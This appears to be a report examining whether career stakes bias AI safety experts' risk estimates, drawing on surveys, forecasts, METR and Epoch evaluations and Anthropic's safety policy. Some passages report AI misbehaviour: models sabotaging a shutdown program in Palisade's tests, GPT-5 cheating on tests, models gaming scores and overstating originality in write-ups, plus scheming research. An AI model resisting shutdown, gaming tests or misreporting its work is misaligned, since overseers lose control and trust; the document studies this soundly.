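Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and compared them by job. Respondents rated the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI on a scale from one (strongly disagree) to five (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Career stakes on both sides would produce differences in this direction, but so would people choosing jobs that match their beliefs. The sample also included at most about ten safety researchers.

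Field randomly assigned participants, most of them academics, to read one of four texts and then asked for their views again. One text was an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of AI, and the others warned of dangers from advanced technology. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this stage, an average of about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. None of the texts argued that the danger was small, so Field could test whether warnings change people's views but not whether safety researchers resist reassurance.

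Many experts did not know the main ideas of AI safety. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including their own survival. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already find the danger implausible may also be less likely to read about it.

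A study of a public event at Harvard University looked more directly at how familiarity affects updating. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event:

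| Familiarity with the subject | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so greater initial worry does not explain why people more familiar with the subject changed their estimates less. But people who know a subject well should change their minds less after hearing familiar arguments, because they have already taken those arguments into account. The table is therefore poor evidence that expertise makes people stubborn.

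It is also poor evidence that experts find reassurance persuasive. Only two of the ten moved down, which could easily be chance, and nobody asked whether they earned a living from AI risk or from building AI. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, and he and Soares suggest that experts may have understood this argument better than others did. Soares has an obvious stake in the danger because he co-wrote the book that the event promoted, but he and Kestin both reported that the experts moved down.

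### Stake, selection or different priors

Career stakes can explain why specialists gave higher estimates than superforecasters, but so can selection. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and the movement has long treated AI as a major risk. The institute chose participants for the adversarial collaboration because they disagreed. The Harvard audience's median estimate was about 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in a large 2023 survey.

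A newer panel of experts gave lower estimates than the tournament's experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, the institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of people (the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The tournament's AI experts had said 5% by 2050. Experts may have become less worried between 2022 and 2026, but the two samples contain different people, which could also explain the drop.

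Selection cannot explain why people still disagree after they meet, but different priors might. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior cannot keep disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge. The theorem does not apply if their priors differ, and participants' priors in the adversarial collaboration seemed to differ a great deal. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

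The groups' answers about the distant future support this explanation. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among concerned participants and 90% among sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as AI halving the human population, the median probabilities were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement about this century was therefore about timing.

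But a stake can also shape a person's prior. A safety researcher may find the comparison with extinct mammals convincing partly because it makes their work important, and nobody measured how much each participant's income or reputation depended on AI risk. Different priors may also explain too much, since any lasting disagreement can be attributed to them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people as evidence arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel began to do this in its eighth round, which repeated a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

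### Sceptics who did not become more worried

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the report on the tournament, asks why the superforecasters were so unmoved by the experts' higher estimates, as well as why the experts were so unmoved by the lower ones. The superforecasters are the closest these studies have to a comparison group without a career stake in AI risk, and they changed their estimates about as little as the experts did, so failure to change an estimate after a debate is not a sign of a career stake. People who suspect AI safety specialists of protecting their careers often ask only why the specialists did not lower their estimates.

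Superforecasters may have a different stake. They are known for sober forecasts based on how often similar events have happened, and a high estimate of an unprecedented disaster would depart from that approach. AI also threatens their standing more directly, since it may soon forecast better than they do. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the institute's summary of a survey on when this will happen. The company may well be right, but it has a stake in the question, just as a safety organisation would in a dispute about AI risk.

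Small movements can also be rational for someone who starts with a very low estimate. A sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already averages 0.1%. Someone at 25% who will eventually learn the truth should expect a 75% chance that their estimate will fall to zero. Concerned participants therefore have much more room for a large revision, but only strong evidence would justify one, and two months of discussion may not have provided any.

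Participants in the adversarial collaboration have already said how they would respond to some possible events by 2030. If METR or a similar group finds an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic should, by their own forecast, raise their estimate of the risk tenfold. If respected alignment researchers become much less worried, most concerned participants should lower their estimates substantially. Researchers could then compare how participants respond with how they said they would, as Tetlock did with political experts, and see whether either group explains away its failures.

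## How AI safety organisations have responded to reassuring evidence

Forecasting contests record how people expect to respond to evidence about AI, but AI safety organisations have already had to respond to some, because the target dates of several predictions about what AI would do have passed since 2019.

### Money and careers

By a rough estimate, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The rest worked on policy, campaigning and recruitment.

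Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety work. In one collection of safety papers, authors thanked it in 120 and the next most-thanked foundation in 10. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. A nonprofit that relies on one foundation has reason to care how large that foundation thinks the risk is. But Moskovitz and another major safety donor, Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the AI company Anthropic, so they have money in AI development as well as AI safety.

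The field depends less on these donors than it used to. In the same collection, safety organisations or funders backed five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and 150 of the 954 from 2026. Most of the recent authors could probably move to another subject without losing their jobs.

### Does alarm pay?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the safety movement, wrote in *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, published by Techdirt in spring 2023, that for some campaigners "AI panic is their product", as well as their career and income. Weiss-Blatt predicted that these campaigners would never admit to being wrong if no catastrophe came. Others have made the same argument about researchers, whose jobs and standing would suffer if the risk turned out to be low.

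The usual reply is that anyone who wanted money would do something else. AI companies pay far more than nonprofits for the same skills. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.

This reply works well for technical researchers, who could earn at least as much elsewhere. It is weaker for campaigners and policy specialists, whose experience may be worth little outside the field. It also does not address standing or identity, which may matter even more to someone who has given up a fortune to warn about a danger.

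The same accusation can also be made against AI companies' staff and investors, who lose money if governments decide that the technology is too dangerous to sell. For many of them, the sums are much larger than a nonprofit salary. Field's survey found the most scepticism about AI risk in industry and the least among safety researchers. Either group's stake could explain this difference.

Companies may gain from alarm too. Weiss-Blatt argued that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was advertising AI's power when he spoke of being scared of it, and quoted the journalist Brian Merchant making the same point. If so, a company has mixed interests, because it benefits when customers and investors think its models are powerful but suffers if regulators think they are uncontrollable. An AI company's warnings are therefore not automatically more believable because they seem to go against its interests.

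### GPT-2, a warning withdrawn in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose. It released a small version but withheld the largest, because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity.

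OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. By then, two computer science graduates had published their own copy of it. A survey by Cornell University researchers had found that people thought the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the August version's. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 seems to have been a false alarm for that model. Little harm followed, and precautions cannot explain why, because OpenAI dropped its restrictions within the year and anyone could download the model from November. OpenAI had never given a probability of harm, though, so nobody can say whether it revised its estimate by the right amount.

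Some of the misuse OpenAI feared came with later models. In May 2024 it reported stopping five covert influence campaigns that were using its models, although the models did not seem to have helped any of them reach a much larger audience. People were right to treat the lack of apparent misuse in late 2019 as evidence about GPT-2, but went too far if they applied it to language models in general.

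### Can a chatbot help a novice make a virus?

In October 2023, RAND, an American research institute, warned that language models might help someone plan a biological attack. It then had small teams plan attacks over several weeks, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. In January 2024 it reported no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. Open Philanthropy had funded RAND's work on AI, so neither the institute nor its funder had an obvious interest in this result.

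The same month, OpenAI published a trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy on questions about making a biological threat by 0.88 points out of 10, and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant. But each group had only about 25 people, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

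Safety researchers still expected later models to help attackers more, and the next results partly supported them. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people using its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a planning exercise as people using only the internet. The company added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help an attacker.

A more realistic trial was more reassuring. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes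 both a slight hindrance and substantial help.

The results appeared in February 2026, when companies were already selling newer models. Anyone trying to reassure people about AI faces this problem. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that current models give novices serious help, and a 30% chance that the next generation will acquire the ability if the current one lacks it. The researcher's estimate for the next generation is then 44%. A trial finds no help, a result four times as likely if current models don't give serious help than if they do. The researcher should lower the estimate for current models from 20% to about 6%, but the estimate for the next generation only from 44% to 34%.

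Unlike the Y2K bug, AI models become more capable each year, so "the next model may be different" is often a fair reply to reassuring evidence. But someone could go on giving that reply forever. An outsider could distinguish a fair reply from a refusal to update only if researchers said beforehand what result would change their minds, as some companies try to do with safety thresholds.

### When AI slowed programmers down

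METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worries that AI could speed up AI research and leave people too little time to prepare. In July 2025 it published evidence that such a speed-up was further away than many thought. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

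METR had a stake in AI being seen as dangerous but still published the reassuring result. This took little sacrifice, since the surprising finding made METR better known, but an organisation determined to keep people worried could have withheld it or explained it away.

At least one forecaster with a stake also responded to the evidence. Eli Lifland is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, with human extinction as one of two possible endings. In July 2025 he moved his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2031 to 2033, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The co-authors define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. Lifland attributed the change to "downlift", meaning that AI makes programmers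 slower, and to corrections to the project's forecasting model, which an outsider had publicly criticised in detail the month before.

In February 2026, METR reported new data that pointed the other way. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took about 4% less. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers now refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. The 2025 result may have been right for the tools of early 2025, but within a year it no longer described current tools well.

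### The reception of GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which Altman had promoted heavily, and many users were disappointed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another investor working at the White House, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

METR's measurements gave little support to this. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. At that rate the horizon would double about every six and a half months, slightly faster than the seven months METR had estimated for earlier models. People who had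 expected the trend to continue therefore had no reason to change their view, though those who had believed Altman had good reason to change theirs.

METR also published reassuring conclusions about GPT-5's safety. Before the release, it judged the model unlikely to be hiding its abilities, although it caught the model cheating on many tests (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety, for an article that MIT Technology Review published in December 2025. Most of them expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had before, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The later dates did not weaken their commitment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said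 their case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify many people working on the problem.

The interviewees did change their estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, which is what the evidence concerned, though a sceptic might see their response as a refusal to update. GPT-5 was little evidence of whether a much more capable system would be safe, and a delay of two or three years does not matter much to someone who would want precautions even with 30 years to go. No likely news about timing would therefore lead Toner to stop wanting precautions. To persuade people who hold this view, reassuring evidence would have to show that people can control advanced AI.

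Sacks and Krishnan had the opposite stake, and their conclusion went well beyond the evidence, because one disappointing product could not disprove a forecast about the next several years.

### Forecasters who added years

The *AI 2027* team have published their median dates for AGI often enough for outsiders to follow the revisions:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
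| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

For most of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their forecasts for advanced AI, even though *AI 2027*, their best-known work, gave them an obvious reputation to protect. Journalists treated the change as an embarrassment. The team replied that when *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was their single most likely year but no longer the median for either man.

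Forecast dates for AGI would normally slip somewhat even without new evidence. If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves back a year for every year that passes without AGI. The forecast time remaining is therefore a better measure of whether someone's view has changed. Kokotajlo's grew from just over three years in April 2025 to almost five in January 2026, and Lifland's grew from about six years to nine. Both had therefore become less alarmed about timing than the passage of time alone would explain.

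In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Company revenue had grown slightly faster than they predicted, while scores on a well-known programming test had grown much more slowly. At 65% of the pace, the events they had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%, which would make those events start earlier, in about August 2027.

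Lifland's earlier record is a reason for caution about the usual suspicion of insiders. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were "biased toward / selected for" them. This was a reasonable correction for a selection effect, but AI then advanced faster than he expected, and his median estimate fell by almost thirty years in less than four years. Kokotajlo, the sort of insider he had discounted, hardly had to change his estimate.

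These are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A later date usually means more time to prepare and so somewhat less danger, but neither forecaster reported a new probability of catastrophe.

### Reassurance overtaken in 2026

By April 2026 the direction had changed again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called such forecasts much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from about 5 to 66 hours.

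METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the old doubling time of seven months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. METR used a new set of harder tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but 27 hours is close to Cotra's original January forecast, which may have needed less correction than she thought.

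METR has publicised the weaknesses of this measure too. METR (2026) noted that all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. *How to game the METR plot* criticises the AI safety community for making "huge updates" from a graph based on very few tasks. In its November tests, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments.

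Safety researchers who had treated GPT-5 and the finding that AI tools slowed programmers down as minor setbacks turned out to be right about the pace of AI progress. Anyone who had concluded from those results that progress was slowing had relaxed too soon, though none of this proves that AI will cause a catastrophe.

### A report that changed forecasts in five days

On 5 November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave the most alarming evidence of the year. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic had let METR see confidential information, then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

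Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single reason for their forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo had given the first milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

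In 2025 the same people had taken about nine months to move their dates back by a few years. They revised more slowly after reassuring news than after alarming news, which looks like the pattern a career stake would produce. Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first written a largely approving guide to METR's report, complained that people's updates were "suspiciously asymmetric".

Speed alone does not show whether the team was biased towards alarm, because the two bodies of evidence were not equally strong. In the team's August model, acceleration as great as METR's report implied had less than a 4% chance. A forecaster who trusts the report should change their forecast a lot after seeing something they thought so unlikely. The 2025 evidence arrived in smaller pieces. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened the team's timelines only slightly,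 so the team had not been taking every opportunity to raise the alarm.

The harder question is how far to trust a report whose best evidence outsiders cannot see. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, changed his own view after more thought, and gave several reasons:

- Anthropic had probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which could explain much of the acceleration.
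- Analysts had relied on informal staff polls in which people reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Even a sevenfold gain would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, which he found unbelievable.
- Google DeepMind had caught up with its rivals, which would be surprising if AI were already giving the leaders a decisive advantage.
- Faster AI research would not necessarily lead to AI that is better than people at everything.

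Tadepalli preferred a survey in which OpenAI's typical researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the newest models. He calculated that this implied the models sped up research work about 1.3 times and overall progress by 10% to 12%, far below the 70% that the *AI 2027* team attributed to AI at Anthropic. His figure is probably too low, as he accepts, because the survey compared the newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI.

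Other writers also drew narrower conclusions than the *AI 2027* team did. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, came to think it much more likely that AI research would soon be automated, but only moderately more likely that a runaway acceleration would follow, since a shortage of computing power might still slow progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worried that some people were overreacting, but thought that many were only making changes they should have made months before. On that reading, the sudden alarm of November arose partly because people had earlier updated too little and stayed too reassured.

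### What Epoch AI found

Less than a month before METR's report, the research group Epoch AI had published contrary evidence. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of processor time and had no internet access.

Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how slow its method was. It also seemed to have copied existing techniques. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their write-ups made the results sound more original than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match the human method.

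In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Epoch's results are compatible with METR's, because AI could greatly speed up human researchers and still be unable to carry out a whole project. Epoch tested models already on sale on one research problem, while METR had inside access to a company. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research and that progress had been "exceptionally fast". They plan to repeat the test as models improve, so forecasters on both sides could say now what score would change their minds.

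### Researchers who grew more hopeful

A few prominent safety researchers have become less worried about the danger itself, not only about how soon it might arrive. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned of extinction since 2023, told Fortune in January 2026 that he had become much more optimistic over the previous year. He credited work at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to design AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The same month, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that aligning AI was not a solved problem but increasingly looked solvable. One reason he gave was that newer models misbehave less in automated tests.

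Both had spent years on the problem, and both could credit their own field with the improvement, as Peter de Jager did with Y2K. Such optimism may help with fundraising, since donors like to support work that is succeeding. Leike also works for a company that needs customers to believe its models are safe.

It is much harder to find a well-known safety researcher who has announced that the danger was never serious. This may be because the evidence does not support that claim, or because researchers who come to believe it leave quietly for other work.

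### Scheming machines and signing chimpanzees

Safety researchers both produce and interpret much of the alarming evidence about AI. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI schemes when it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

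Those earlier researchers had attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in studies of scheming. Many lacked a control condition, such as the same task without the instruction that might have prompted the bad behaviour. Many also described models as wanting or intending things when simpler explanations were available. A small, close-knit group who already expected AI to be dangerous had written most of the papers, which increased the risk of motivated reasoning.

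The ape studies also include one of the clearest cases of an expert giving up a prized claim. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, spent years on a project to teach signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, and at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. After studying video recordings, he noticed that Nim was mostly copying his teachers, and in 1979 he announced that the experiment had failed.

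In a 2025 dispute, safety researchers checked one another in a similar way. Palisade Research, the group that Ladish runs, reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a program meant to shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, safety researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. When they told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on a wider range of models and reported that some still interfered with the shutdown, up to 97% of the time in certain tests.

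Ambiguous instructions therefore explained only part of the original result, and researchers found this out within months. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had a stake in AI being dangerous because they were safety researchers, but they also worked for a company that sells AI, which gave them a stake in its being safe. It hardly matters which stake was stronger, because anyone could easily repeat their experiment.

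Defenders of scheming research can also say that intentions don't matter, since a model that disables its monitoring software is a problem whether it is plotting or imitating a story about plotting. That is a good reason to take the behaviour seriously, but studies still need the control condition because engineers must know what causes the behaviour to prevent it.

### A close-knit field

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described how the field forms its beliefs, looking at four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In their account, these reinforce one another. Without anyone exaggerating, a student might read about the danger on a forum, take advice from an organisation that ranks it among the world's most important problems, get a grant from a foundation that agrees, and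 then publish work that the next student reads on the same forum.

Lifland's records show that he moved his median AGI forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He thinks this was partly because he had been spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. They may have persuaded him with good arguments, or he may have just got used to their view. He says he has forgotten exactly why he changed his mind.

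Ahmed and colleagues did not measure how anyone responded to evidence, and they did not compare the field with any other. Climate scientists and virologists also share conferences, funders and assumptions, and this does not make them wrong. Critics of AI safety have their own communities too. AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as discrimination, compete with safety researchers for attention and often dismiss AGI as a distraction.

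The description also fits the field of 2024 or earlier better than the field of 2026, when most safety papers came from people with no visible connection to the field's organisations or funders. These newcomers would make a useful comparison group. If close-knit communities make people slower to revise their estimates, newcomers should revise theirs further than established safety researchers after seeing the same reassuring result. Newcomers may also have read less of the earlier evidence, so a fair comparison would have to record what each group knew beforehand.

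## Practices that could make a risk estimate easier to lower

An organisation that depends on a hazard cannot easily remove its experts' career stakes, but it can change what they lose when they lower a risk estimate. Researchers have tested some ways of doing this, mostly outside hazard assessment, and AI safety organisations have adopted a few of them.

### Stating in advance what would count

Experts can usually find a reason to discount a result they dislike. This is harder if they have already written down which result would lower their estimate, and by how much. Committing in advance works against motivated reasoning because experts have to judge the method before they know which conclusion it will support. It may also reduce blame asymmetry, since an official who stands down under a published rule can point to the rule if things go wrong. In Li's model, consultants repeat a report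 they doubt because consistency looks like ability, but an expert who has announced the conditions for changing an estimate can change it when they are met and still be consistent.

Psychologists have tried a strong version of this, called a registered report. Reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal decides whether to publish, before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

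Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap. Part of it may also arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, such as findings they want to replicate. The study counted published results and didn't measure beliefs, and a psychologist can publish an unwelcome result and still believe the theory. Registered reports therefore make reassuring evidence more likely to be published, but nobody has shown that they make experts accept it.

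Someone also needs to check that a plan was followed. In ordinary preregistration, researchers post a plan publicly, but no journal has agreed to publish the results. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 such plans with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies left out planned hypotheses, 57% added new ones and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. Departing from a plan can be sensible, as Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Comparing dream to reality*, but readers need to know about it. An expert who promises to lower an estimate after a certain result could also quietly drop that promise.

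### Can a safety level come back down?

AI developers have also written advance statements. Since 2023, Anthropic has had a policy linking thresholds of AI ability to safeguards, which it originally grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 it applied the third level, ASL-3, to its new model Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model, and programs that monitored conversations and blocked help with biological weapons.

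Anthropic did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the safeguards precautionary and says the company could not rule out the need for them. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required Anthropic to show that a model was well below a threshold or else act as if the model had crossed it. This can be a sensible rule when the possible harm is enormous. But it allows a company to adopt stricter safeguards without firm evidence of danger, so it matters whether the company can later remove them.

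Under the terms, Anthropic could return to ASL-2 if its continuing evaluation of the model showed that the earlier safeguards were sufficient. But when it explained its decision, it named no date or test result that would settle the question. American officials had also begun a precaution in 1976 without agreeing on what evidence would lead them to stop it. Anthropic's policy required it to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards every year, but mainly to confirm that they were suitable and sound rather than to check whether a model still needed them.

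Anthropic kept the safeguards and explained in February that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. If, for example, 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones pass a test, a pass should raise the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only about 22%. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

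Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to keeping its ASL-3 measures "equally or more robust" over time. It seems to include no option of returning to ASL-2. If a trial showed that current models give novices little help, Anthropic would therefore have to change the policy before weakening its safeguards.

The more likely reason for this is that models keep improving, though a sceptic might see it as a precaution that can only grow. Anthropic also has an incentive to remove the safeguards, because they use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

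Anthropic has relaxed one threshold after deciding that the danger was smaller than it had thought. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 and should lead only to more tests and faster preparation. The change is an example of a developer lowering a risk estimate, but it also served the company's interest in releasing more capable models.

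In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to make a case that each model was safe enough. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative. The change may produce better judgements, but it removes much of the protection that a registered report provides, because staff can choose which evidence to emphasise after seeing it.

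A written threshold can still help outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research. A model can now meet it if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. That estimate may not measure exactly the same thing, but because the definition is published, anyone can ask Anthropic whether the threshold has been met.

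### Declaring an interest

When experts cannot give up a stake, the usual remedy is to declare it. The declaration is meant to help other people discount the expert's estimate by the right amount, but it does not directly make the estimate more accurate.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In the experiment, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more if the guess was high. The guessers did not discount the biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice worse, because advisers felt morally free to exaggerate and expected the guessers to discount what they said.

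Suppose a virologist privately puts a risk at 6% but tells the public 8%. After declaring a stake, the virologist feels free to say 14%, and the public subtracts four points for bias. The public now believes 10%, which is further from the virologist's private estimate than the original 8%.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. For a hazard, this would mean publishing a specialist's estimate beside one from someone without a career stake in it, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with experts and superforecasters.

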